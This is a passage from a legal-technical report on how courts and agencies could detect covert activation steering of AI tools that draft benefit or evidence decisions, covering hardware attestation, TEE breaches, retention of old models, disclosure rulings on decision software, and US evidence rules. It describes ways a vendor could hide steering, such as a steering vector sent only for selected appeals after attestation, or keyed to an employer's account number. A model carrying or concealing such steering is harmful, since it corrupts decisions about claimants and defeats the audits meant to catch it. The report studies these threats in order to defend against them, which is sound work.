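Suppose a claimant challenges a denial and the agency produces the certificate for the tool's draft. Bicakci lists five checks, which a court's expert could run without the vendor's help:

1. The hardware's signature is genuine and traces back to the manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches the published manifest.
3. The hash of the answer matches the draft in the certificate.
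4. The hash of the application matches the document the party filed.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute.

Software can run these checks quickly, but they don't show what the approved hashes stand for. To rule out steering built into the approved system, the expert would have to obtain the source code, build the software from it and confirm that the result has the approved hash. Schnabl and colleagues propose that vendors publish their build instructions so that anyone can do this. The expert could then check the code and settings for anything that changes activations or probabilities. For a private model, the expert would also need confidential access to the weights to look for a steering vector hidden in a bias term.

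The expert should also compare the draft with the ruling the referee signed, since a valid certificate for a draft provides little evidence about a ruling the referee rewrote.

A failed check does not prove that anyone steered the tool. If the vendor installed a security update and the agency forgot to approve the new hash, the measurement would no longer match the approved hash, even though the tool's answers had not changed. The court would know that the tool differed from the approved one, and would need a replay check or the vendor's records to find out how.

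### Keeping old models and protecting case files

A hash can confirm that a file is the original, but nobody can recreate the file from it. If the vendor deletes a model after replacing it, the certificates for the model's old decisions remain valid, but no one can re-run those decisions. The agency's contract should therefore require someone to keep the weights, serving software, vectors and document collection until the last possible appeal has ended.

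Storage is a minor obstacle. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and even a 400-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fits on an ordinary disk. A bigger obstacle may be vendors' reluctance to share the weights, which they regard as trade secrets. They could deposit an encrypted copy with an independent custodian, who would release it only under a court order.

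Agencies can't count on a vendor's ordinary logs to last that long. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google kept its own for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have it retain no data. This option protects claimants' medical and financial records, but it leaves the vendor with no record of the decision. The safest arrangement is for the agency to keep the complete log and for the vendor to keep no data.

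The log would then hold very sensitive material, including drafts that a judge considered and rejected. The agency could encrypt the entries, publish only salted commitments (which include the random number r), and open a single entry when a court orders it. Bicakci's bundle contains the answer in readable form, so an adjudicator should not publish it.

### Where the evidence can fail

Attestation can miss settings that the software loads after the processor has taken its measurement. Duddu and colleagues describe such a gap in KNOX, which sets different restrictions on the agent for each prompt. The hardware's report covers the machine's state at launch and does not directly confirm that those restrictions took effect. The researchers suggest adding the settings to a separate measurement that the hardware can update while the machine runs, but leave this for future work.

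A steering vector sent with a request could evade the check in the same way. The vendor could launch the approved software, pass the check, and then send a vector only for selected appeals. To prevent this, the approved software should either reject all steering vectors or add every setting to the signed record before applying it.

Flaws in the attested software are another risk. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches in quick succession at companies that sell AI services inside TEEs. At Phala, a server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware had correctly identified the company's software, but the software had weaknesses that an attacker exploited between 6 and 8 November 2026 to run malicious code.

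Public code doesn't help unless someone competent reads it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these services share. Volunteers had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July and had noticed one of the weaknesses, but they hadn't realized how an attacker could use it.

The hardware is also vulnerable. Researchers have recently extracted secrets from TEEs by tampering with the machines' memory, and someone who extracted a signing key could produce false attestations. Duddu and colleagues say KNOX's guarantees depend on manufacturers fixing this vulnerability. KNOX's security analysis excludes attackers with physical access to the machine, but a vendor that steers its own tool may own the machine. An agency could reduce this risk by running the tool in a data centre that the vendor's staff can't enter.

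It could also require attestations from two makes of hardware, so that a forger would have to defeat both. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that the weights and case files would then be in two places, and breaking into either one would expose them.

Even perfect attestation would not show that a decision was fair. If training had biased a model toward rating certain claimants as less credible, every biased draft would still come with a valid certificate. The claimant's expert could at least use the certificate to identify exactly which model to test.

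### What vendors offer

Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, and more briefly Amazon's Bedrock, as it stood on 22 May 2026. None of the four let customers use attestation to verify what ran when they used its models over the internet. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines but did not offer the same protection for those model services. If Nevada's Google-run tool uses Vertex AI, the state could not have obtained an attested draft then.

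No vendor supplied a certificate for each answer or a zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic and Google signed parts of a model's reasoning, but only so that their own systems could recognise the text when a customer sent it back. A court or other outsider could not use those signatures to establish where an answer came from.

Ansari estimates that attested inference is two to three years away if regulators demanded it. He says the technology already exists and attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions. He estimates roughly five to ten years for certificates for each answer and zero-knowledge proofs. His review excludes Microsoft's Azure because, he says, it mostly resells OpenAI's models. But according to Bicakci, Azure already has a service that runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), with a published policy listing the approved versions of the model, software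 and system prompt.

The market has changed since May. In September, the Canadian company Cohere added TEEs to Model Vault, its service for businesses. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all of the service's software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't leak data. An auditor could search the same code for steering. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI announced on 25 November that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The service runs OpenAI's models in attested environments. FlashProve is still a prototype, but it makes the five-to-ten-year estimate for zero-knowledge proofs look too long.

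Cohere and OpenAI mainly promise privacy, meaning that the vendor can't see the customer's data. An agency would also need a certificate for each decision, a list of every activation and probability edit, and a promise to keep old models. Rather than wait for the big vendors to offer these, it could run a model with public weights on rented machines with TEEs, much as the KNOX team did, and write the manifest itself. It would have to accept a smaller model than the best commercial ones and find an outside body to inspect its work.

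## What have courts done when the workings of decision software were disputed?

Few vendors supply certificates yet, so a claimant who suspects steering would probably have to ask a court to order the vendor to disclose its software and records. No published ruling appears to deal with activation steering, but people have challenged secret decision software, from breath testers to risk scores, for almost twenty years, and the results show how much access a claimant can expect. Two of the disputes, over DNA software in New York and branch accounting software in the UK, revealed facts that were missing from the official descriptions or contradicted by them.

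### A written warning instead of access

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. His pre-sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's program for rating a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. He scored high on all three scales, and the judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation.

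Northpointe treated the program's weighting of each factor as a trade secret. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that this secrecy kept him from checking the scores' accuracy. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin denied his request in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, could check the 21 listed questions and answers about his record, and could argue that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

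However, Loomis could check only the inputs to the calculation, such as his number of arrests, and not how much each arrest raised his score. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said it only compared men with other men.

Instead of ordering access, the court required a written warning in every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must tell the judge that:

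- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- Northpointe designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

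The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges can consider a score when making decisions about supervising someone in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor.

These warnings would help little if someone changed the tool after validation, because they list weaknesses that researchers already knew about. The court wanted the list updated as new data arrived, but officials can't add a change that the vendor hasn't disclosed. A judge who reads that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether they have changed since last year.

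### Scores that nobody could reproduce

A year later, a federal court in Texas took a stricter view of secrecy. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program that estimates each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. Its maker, SAS, kept the code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone else to do so, yet it aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

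In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union and several teachers asked the United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas to stop the district from ending contracts because of teachers' software-generated scores. The court let their due process claim go ahead. Their expert had been unable to reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Each score also depended on everyone else's, so a teacher couldn't verify her own without the data behind all of them. When the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct the score, because that meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed other teachers' results.

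The judge relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had been destroyed before the controllers could have them retested. The appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to test the samples.

In Houston, the judge did not order SAS to reveal anything, writing that the right remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The case then settled. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

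This is probably the most useful of the US rulings here for a benefits claimant who suspects tampering. The judge defined an accurate score as one that the vendor's own algorithm produces from the right data, on properly tested and maintained software. A secretly steered draft would not meet that definition, even if the declared model had passed every validation study. *Banks* also suggests an argument against a vendor that deletes the model version behind a disputed decision, since the claimant can no longer test it.

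The ruling has limits. A trial-level court issued it before any trial, so other courts need not follow it. The judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He also found it hard to believe, given the district's policies, that a hearing officer could ignore the score, whereas an agency like Nevada's could reply that its referees are free to reject the draft.

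### One DNA program, opposite rulings

TrueAllele is a program for analysing DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for traditional methods. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data if the defendant contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A high ratio is evidence that the defendant's DNA is in the sample. The program has about 170,000 lines of source code, which its maker, Cybergenetics, keeps secret.

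*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) compares two cases in which defendants asked for that code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial judge ordered disclosure, but the appeals court cancelled the order because the defence hadn't shown a specific enough need. The appeals court noted that the defence's own declaration showed a good understanding of the method, which patents and articles also described. It also accepted validation studies and testimony that came largely from Mark Perlin, the program's developer. On this reasoning, learning more about the published method can weaken a defendant's case for seeing the code.

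Six years later, a New Jersey court disagreed. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. Before cross-examining Perlin, the defence asked for the code and its development records. Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection that allowed only handwritten notes and carried an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. Perlin estimated that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

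In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed a trial judge's refusal to order more access. It ordered full access under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and what they can do with it. The court said that a defendant must first show a particular need for access, and that judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case.

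The court's main reason was that a sound method can be coded incorrectly. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies, and none of the earlier rulings in TrueAllele's favour had considered whether the code carried out the method correctly. The court decided only that Pickett's expert should be able to check the code, and did not find that TrueAllele was faulty.

This ruling is more helpful than *Chubbs* to someone who suspects a late change. The order covers bug reports and change logs as well as the code, so an expert could see what the programmers changed and when. Upturn, a non-profit that filed a brief in the case, argued that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the State had cited. Each update could have introduced errors that those studies could not detect.

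Most courts have sided with Cybergenetics. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed disclosure of TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order it in 21. The exceptions were *Pickett*, the federal case *Ellis* and the Virginia case *Watson*. The courts applied several tests for scientific evidence, but they usually declined to order disclosure whichever test they used.

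The 21 refusals are weaker authority than 21 independent decisions would be, because the courts were often following one another. Many cited a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that had relied on two validation studies, both written or co-written by Perlin. The three exceptions are among the more recent cases, and in each, the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

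### The step that the documentation left out

The most important of those errors was in the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, then examined the code and found that it did not match the method in the validation studies.

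DNA programs compare samples at several places on the genome, called loci. FST sometimes dropped a locus from the calculation without telling the analyst. A published extract of the code shows that it did so when the frequencies of the genetic variants in the sample at that locus added up to more than 0.97. Variants that nearly everyone has do little to identify who contributed to the sample, so a programmer could have thought it reasonable to leave the locus out.

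Even a weak locus can affect the result, because the program multiplies the ratios for the separate loci:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

If three loci have ratios of 20, 10 and 0.5, their product is 100. The third locus slightly favours the defendant, so dropping it doubles the result to 200. Dropping a locus with a ratio of 2 would instead halve the result. These numbers are illustrative, but the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, concluded that the real program had been overestimating the likelihood of guilt.

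The office's publications and validation materials did not mention the step. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists who advised the New Jersey court, said that sworn testimony had also described a different method from the one the program used, and that the discovery led a court to overturn a high-profile conviction. Several validation studies had not revealed the problem, and there is some indication that programmers added the step after one of them.

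These accounts don't establish that anyone meant to harm defendants. But the step worked much as conditional steering would, since it affected only some cases and the output looked normal. An analyst could have testified honestly about FST and still described it incorrectly to the court. The medical examiner's office both developed and used FST, so buying software from a public body instead of a private vendor doesn't remove the risk.

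### Fixing software that a court has already reviewed

Before *Pickett*, in *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court made the company Draeger disclose the source code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester that police used on drivers. Outside reviewers found significant errors, including one that could produce a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample.

The court still accepted the device but set conditions, including changes to its firmware, the software built into the machine. By 2013 the State had not made all the changes. The court declined to enforce them because the State planned to replace the machines.

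The case shows a problem with one-off reviews. The machine keeps its known faults if the company leaves the code alone, but if the company fixes them, police will be using a version that the court's reviewers have not examined and that could include other changes. An agency with an AI tool could record the hash of the reviewed version and have an independent expert check every difference in the next one. That would take far less work than reviewing the whole program again, although a retrained model would also need new tests because nobody can tell what changed weights do from a list of differences.

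### Remote access to Post Office accounts

The Horizon scandal in the UK is the closest precedent for someone secretly altering a live system. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, an accounting system, to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to cover many of the shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them based on Horizon's figures.

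Many subpostmasters said the system was wrong but had little means of proving it. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the helpline about unexplained losses. When the Post Office sued him for about £26,000, he couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court held that he had to show the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost, and the order to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. English courts also presumed that computers were working properly, which made a challenge harder.

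For years the Post Office denied that anyone could remotely change a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster knowing. This mattered because a subpostmaster's main defence was often that someone or something else had caused the loss. If nobody else could change the records, suspicion fell on the subpostmaster or the branch's staff.

Evidence in a group lawsuit by 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, disproved the denial. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team in the early 2000s, testified that he and his colleagues had accessed branch systems remotely and changed data. A Fujitsu witness at first disputed Roll's account, then corrected his own evidence. The claimants also obtained Fujitsu's record of faults, the Known Error Log, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing.

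In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, without a subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that looked as if the branch had entered it. He also found that software errors could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

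Remote access alone did not prove that a Fujitsu employee, or a software error, had changed a particular branch's account. According to the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, logs of the most powerful user accounts began only in 2009, and until 2015 they showed when staff had logged in and out but not what they had done. An agency whose vendor can steer a model remotely would have the same problem if its logs recorded only logins.

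Horizon also shows why an agency's denial is not enough. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu for much of what it knew about the system, and an agency that sends its cases to a vendor's model may know even less. A claimant's lawyer should ask for sworn evidence from the vendor's engineers, who know what access they have to the model.

### Why claimants get stuck

Companies and agencies resist access with much the same arguments from case to case. The table draws on arguments that Cen and colleagues identify, and its last column considers a tool that someone may have changed.

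| Argument against access | Where it came up | Problem if someone changed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Published descriptions of the method are enough | *Chubbs*, *Loomis* | They may not mention the change |
| Existing tests are enough | *Chubbs*, *Loomis*, *Pickett* | The tests may be older than the change |
| A person made the decision | Canadian visa refusals | The altered output may have influenced that person |
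| The software is a trade secret | *Loomis*, *Pickett* | So is the change, unless a court orders access |
| Disclosure would breach other people's privacy | Michigan unemployment cases | Steering may show up only across many people's files |
| Disclosure costs too much | Michigan unemployment cases | The vendor's own record-keeping may have raised the cost |
| The records no longer exist | Canadian visa refusals | The deleted records may have been the only evidence |

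The Canadian cases concerned Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that immigration officers used to review visa applications. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the government described Chinook as a way of organising information, and the court accepted that the officer had made the decision. The court therefore saw little relevance in the officer's working notes. The applicants couldn't have examined the spreadsheets anyway, because the department deleted them every day. The judge remarked that daily deletion might not be best practice but did not order the department to stop.

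Claimants did better in Michigan, where the state used a system called MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 to accuse people of unemployment fraud, with no human involved in the decisions. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. When claimants sued the contractors, the companies invoked trade secrecy, the unemployment agency invoked claimants' privacy, and another state department estimated that compliance could cost over $1 million. The court rejected all three objections to disclosure. The claimants' expert on algorithms still could not testify because the claimants had not followed the rules for disclosing his evidence. The case settled in 2023 for $180,000, shared among four people.

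People challenging MiDAS could point to obvious victims and to an error rate measured by a public auditor. A claimant with one ordinary-looking denial has no such evidence. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because courts won't order access until the claimant has evidence of a fault, and the claimant can't get that evidence without access. They propose a three-part test to help judges resolve such disputes.

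The cases also suggest ways to challenge software whose workings are hidden. Pickett's lawyers pointed to errors in other DNA programs, which a court order had helped to expose. The subpostmasters had an insider who knew what Fujitsu could do. The Houston teachers did not have to find a mistake, because their inability to check the scores was itself the constitutional problem. Someone who suspects steering could start with an outside test, because a significant difference between the tool's outputs and the declared model's would give a judge a specific reason to order more disclosure.

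Cen and colleagues argue that claimants can sometimes substitute one kind of access for another, for example by using the tool's logs and permission to run many queries instead of the model's internals. That could be enough to show that a tool treats one employer's appeals differently, but not that a steering vector caused the difference.

### When refusing access makes sense

The companies' concerns are real. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed software similar to TrueAllele, and a competitor could save years of work by copying its code. A court can punish a leak that violates a protective order, but it can't make the code secret again. A breach would also be hard to trace if a reviewer later applied what he had learned to a rival product.

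Ordinary testing can find errors without exposing the code. STRmix, another DNA program, had a fault that affected 60 criminal cases, and according to Heimdahl and Matthews, 24 of them needed new likelihood ratios. The *Pickett* court used STRmix as an argument for code review. Early in its opinion, it said analysts found the errors after a court forced disclosure, but it later acknowledged that testing had detected them first. The professional guidelines the State cited for DNA software also call for testing, not code review.

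Another objection is that courts could decide far fewer cases, and victims would wait longer, if any software error entitled a defendant to months of further argument. Every large program contains errors, and most of them don't change the result. New Jersey's Attorney General argued that the law doesn't require scientific evidence to be infallible. A benefits agency that decides 10,000 appeals a year couldn't fund a separate expert review for each one.

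I find these arguments persuasive when independent testers have run a fixed version on cases like the disputed one and the vendor can show that the same version produced the decision. They are much weaker when nobody can establish which version ran. FST had passed its validation studies, but the studies had missed a step and so did not protect defendants from it.

Courts can also reduce the burden of access. Judges in patent and copyright cases routinely let experts examine source code under protective orders. New Jersey's Appellate Division noted that a model order from a federal court in Northern California, which hears many valuable patent cases, has no automatic financial penalty. The Attorney General conceded at the hearing that disclosure would not harm the State's case. One independent review of each version of an AI tool could serve every claimant whose case went through that version.

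### What a code review would reveal about steering

A source-code review works best when the code contains the rule the reviewer is looking for. In FST, the reviewer could read the 0.97 threshold and see what the program did when a locus exceeded it. A language model has no such readable rule for deciding whether a claimant had good cause to quit, because its decision comes from billions of weights.

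The code could still reveal that someone had built steering into the tool. An expert who read the serving software might find an instruction to add a vector at layer 40, the vector's strength, and the condition that triggers it, such as an employer's account number. The change log might show who added the instruction and when. This would be strong evidence of an undisclosed modification and would contradict a vendor who had sworn there was none.

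The expert could find out what the vector does only by running appeals through the tool. The inspection that Cybergenetics offered would not have allowed this, because Adams could not have run the code. Copying one vector of 4,096 numbers by hand, as the inspection rules required, would take nearly six hours at five seconds a number.

The wording of the request also matters, because a vendor could hand over its source code but withhold the vector by arguing that it is data. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about software that screens job applicants, the claimants asked for data from evaluations of the tool. According to Cen and colleagues, Workday replied that no such data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", and the court accepted this. A claimant who suspects steering should therefore ask for everything that could change the answer, including the weights,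 vectors, configuration files and hidden instructions, as they stood on the day of the decision.

A review that finds nothing suspicious would not prove that the tool was unmodified, because the vendor could have hidden the steering vector outside the code or removed the steering code before the expert arrived. The expert would still need a hash or attestation from the time of the decision, and a replay of the claimant's case.

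## Would the rules of evidence expose a steered tool?

Someone who can't access a tool's code may still be able to keep its output out of a trial. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence govern admissibility, and the party offering evidence (the proponent) has to show that it qualifies. The drafters of the relevant rules had human experts, X-rays and computer records in mind, and the rules don't address models changed after testing.

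Suppose a software company sues a former engineer, claiming that she copied its code for her new employer. The company offers a report from an AI tool that compared the two programs and concluded that she had. Before selling the tool, its vendor tested it on 400 pairs of programs that different people had written independently. The tool wrongly called 20 of them copies, an error rate of 5%. Someone at the vendor later added a steering vector that favours a finding of copying. If the vector would make the tool wrongly call another 30 of the pairs copies, the true error rate is now 12.5%. The software company doesn't know about the vector and cites the 5% in good faith.

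### A genuine report can still be wrong

Authentication means showing that an item is what its proponent claims it is, which is separate from showing that it is reliable. For example, a scale that reads five kilograms too high produces a genuine printout with the wrong weight on it.

Rule 901(a) also sets a lower standard of proof than Rule 702. To authenticate an item, the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is genuine. Under Rule 702, the proponent must persuade the judge that the expert testimony is more likely than not reliable.

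Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction by letting a proponent authenticate an item by describing the process or system behind it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The company could call the employee who ran the comparison, have him describe the tool, and produce the vendor's study. That would probably be enough, and nothing in the rule would prompt anyone to ask whether the tool had changed since the study.

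Whether the steering affects the report's authenticity depends on how the company describes the report. If the company says only that the tool produced it on 3 March, the statement is true and the steering doesn't make the report less authentic. If the company says that the version in the study produced it, the statement is false, and proof of the vector would undermine the report's authenticity as well as its reliability. The engineer's lawyer should therefore press the company to name the version it is relying on.

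Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a proponent replace the live witness with a signed certificate from a qualified person. The company would have to give written notice before trial and let the engineer inspect the report and the certificate. A technician at the vendor could sign honestly, relying on the study, without knowing about the vector. Such a certificate establishes authenticity but not reliability (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The engineer could therefore still object that the report is unreliable, but the certificate would give her no reason to suspect it.

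Rule 902(14) does help with altered files. It lets a qualified person certify a copy of electronic data by a process of digital identification, usually by comparing hashes. A party could use it to prove that a weights file is identical to the one the vendor tested. But the company doesn't have to do this for the tool behind its report, and a matching weights file would not rule out steering in the serving code.

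### How courts use Rule 901(b)(9)

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule. The proponent had used the rule to authenticate the disputed evidence in only two of them. More often, the judge suggested it or the opposing party argued that the proponent should have used it. Thirteen opinions also mentioned a simpler method, testimony from a witness who knows what the item is. The sample leaves out rulings made without a written opinion, so it may understate how much the rule matters in practice.

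Only one of the cases involved AI. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors wanted to use spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, which someone had allegedly decrypted and organised with AI. The judge refused to admit them all based on a certificate that did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A judge who took the same approach to the engineer's case would want more than the technician's signature.

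*United States v. Gafford* (2025) suggests that the rules might not expose a steered tool. A federal appeals court accepted data from an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, through a witness who was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device". Such a witness could not say whether anyone had changed the software.

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that it concerns whether a whole system works, which is a question of reliability, while the other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to authenticate a particular document, recording or image. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the federal advisory committee's Reporter, agrees that the rule mixes authenticity with reliability, but warns that repeal could make it harder to authenticate readings from simple machines, such as electric scales. The essay's sample included no scales or blood pressure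 monitors, and most of the evidence came from phones, computers and vehicle trackers. The essay concludes that repeal might cause little disruption, but that the rule should perhaps stay for now because it can keep out inaccurate data presented by a lay witness.

The engineer would be worse off if the rule were removed without a replacement. When a proponent calls no expert, the requirement of an accurate result may be the only reason a judge considers whether the tool works.

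### When an expert presents the report

Rule 702 applies if the company calls an expert who relies on the tool. The company must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the expert used reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion applies them reliably to the case.

To judge whether a method is reliable, courts draw on factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its operation, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

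The vendor's study would help the company on testing and error rate, even though the tool has changed since the study measured its 5% error rate. Any publication and general acceptance would also help the company, because they concern the method rather than the copy that ran in March. The engineer's best chance is the factor about standards, under which she can ask who can change the tool and how the vendor records changes.

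The study is weakest as proof that the expert applied the method reliably in this case. If the engineer proves that the vector exists, the company has to show that the steered tool is reliable, and a study of the unsteered tool isn't enough by itself. Without proof of the vector, the judge sees a tested method, a low error rate and a qualified expert.

An expert at least gives the engineer someone to question. In a federal civil case, a party's hired expert normally has to disclose the facts and data behind the opinion before trial, and the other side can question the expert under oath. Even without suspecting tampering, her lawyer can ask how the expert knows that he ran the same version as the one in the study. If he doesn't know, she can argue that the company has not shown that he applied the method reliably.

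The judge might still admit the report and let the jury decide how much weight it deserves. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the advisory committee, says many courts treated Rule 702's requirements as questions of weight for the jury before a 2023 amendment added the standard of proof to the rule's text.

### A proposed rule for AI without an expert

If the company offers no expert, Rule 702 may not apply. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee drafted Rule 707 to cover such cases, then revised it heavily in May 2026.

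| | Draft published in August 2025 | Draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness" | The same, but only if it is "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| What the proponent must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out in full |
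| Need for an expert | None stated | An expert "ordinarily" has to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof |
| Notice | None stated | Reasonable notice, so that the other side has "a fair opportunity to meet it" |
| Exemptions | "The output of simple scientific instruments" | Facts of which a court can take judicial notice because nobody could reasonably dispute them |
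| Definition of AI | None | "A machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set |

The explanatory note to the May draft would help the engineer more than the rule itself would. Under the note, a judge would usually consider whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". The judge would also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, any independent evaluation, and the opponent's access to the system.

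The part about reproducing the output comes closest to exposing steering. If an expert re-ran the comparison on the tested version and got a different answer, that could reveal the change even if nobody had suspected one. But the note doesn't require a re-run, which would be possible only if the vendor had kept the old version, the inputs and the settings.

The note also doesn't direct judges to check that the version in use is the one that passed validation. A judge could find that the 400 test pairs closely resemble the two programs in dispute but still overlook a change in the tool itself. One more sentence in the note could fix this.

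The exception to the expert requirement is riskier. The note gives "convincing validation tests" and objective studies with a low error rate as examples of proof that could replace an expert. If an expert describes the training, validation studies could even overcome the objection that nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The company's study fits the description of convincing tests. A judge who relied on it could admit the steered report even though the study tested only the unsteered tool, and the engineer would have no expert to question.

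The committee had considered a stricter version, which would have required an expert both to establish admissibility and to appear at trial, but members preferred the more flexible one. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) urged the committee to consider whether AI evidence that passes the admissibility test can be "meaningfully tested at trial" without an expert to cross-examine. The stricter version would be safer for steering, because an expert would have to answer questions in front of the jury about changes to the tool.

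### Is there a problem to solve?

The committee received 59 written comments by its February 2026 deadline. Three supported Rule 707 without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report.

The Department of Justice opposed the rule. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department submitted a full-page diagram to show that the rule "would serve little purpose", because existing rules already apply to AI evidence. At the May meeting, its representative said that parties offering AI evidence without an expert was still an anticipated problem, not a real one. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for a January hearing, a witness argued that AI is so technical that a party would take a serious risk by presenting its output without an expert.

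Federal public defenders disagreed, saying that such evidence was already appearing in their cases. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, said that a plain copy of a phone's data, made with Cellebrite, a product police use for this purpose, might need no expert. But if someone feeds the data into an AI tool to infer the suspect's main contacts, she said, the result is an opinion. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee on the rule, said that a judge today could admit that kind of conclusion through a lay witness without scrutiny under Rule 702.

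The American College of Trial Lawyers backed the rule for a similar reason. According to its *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*, AI output often works like expert testimony and so should meet the *Daubert* standard. The Washington Legal Foundation also wanted to keep unreliable AI evidence from juries, but its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule would let in more of it. Other critics feared that the rule would give parties a recognised way to present AI output without an expert. The May draft partly addresses that fear by normally requiring an expert.

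Much of the other criticism concerned the phrase "machine-generated evidence". The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that it could cover appliances and everyday software that courts already accept. The narrower wording fixes that, but *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* notes that ordinary computer output could now escape any check on its reliability if a lay witness presents it.

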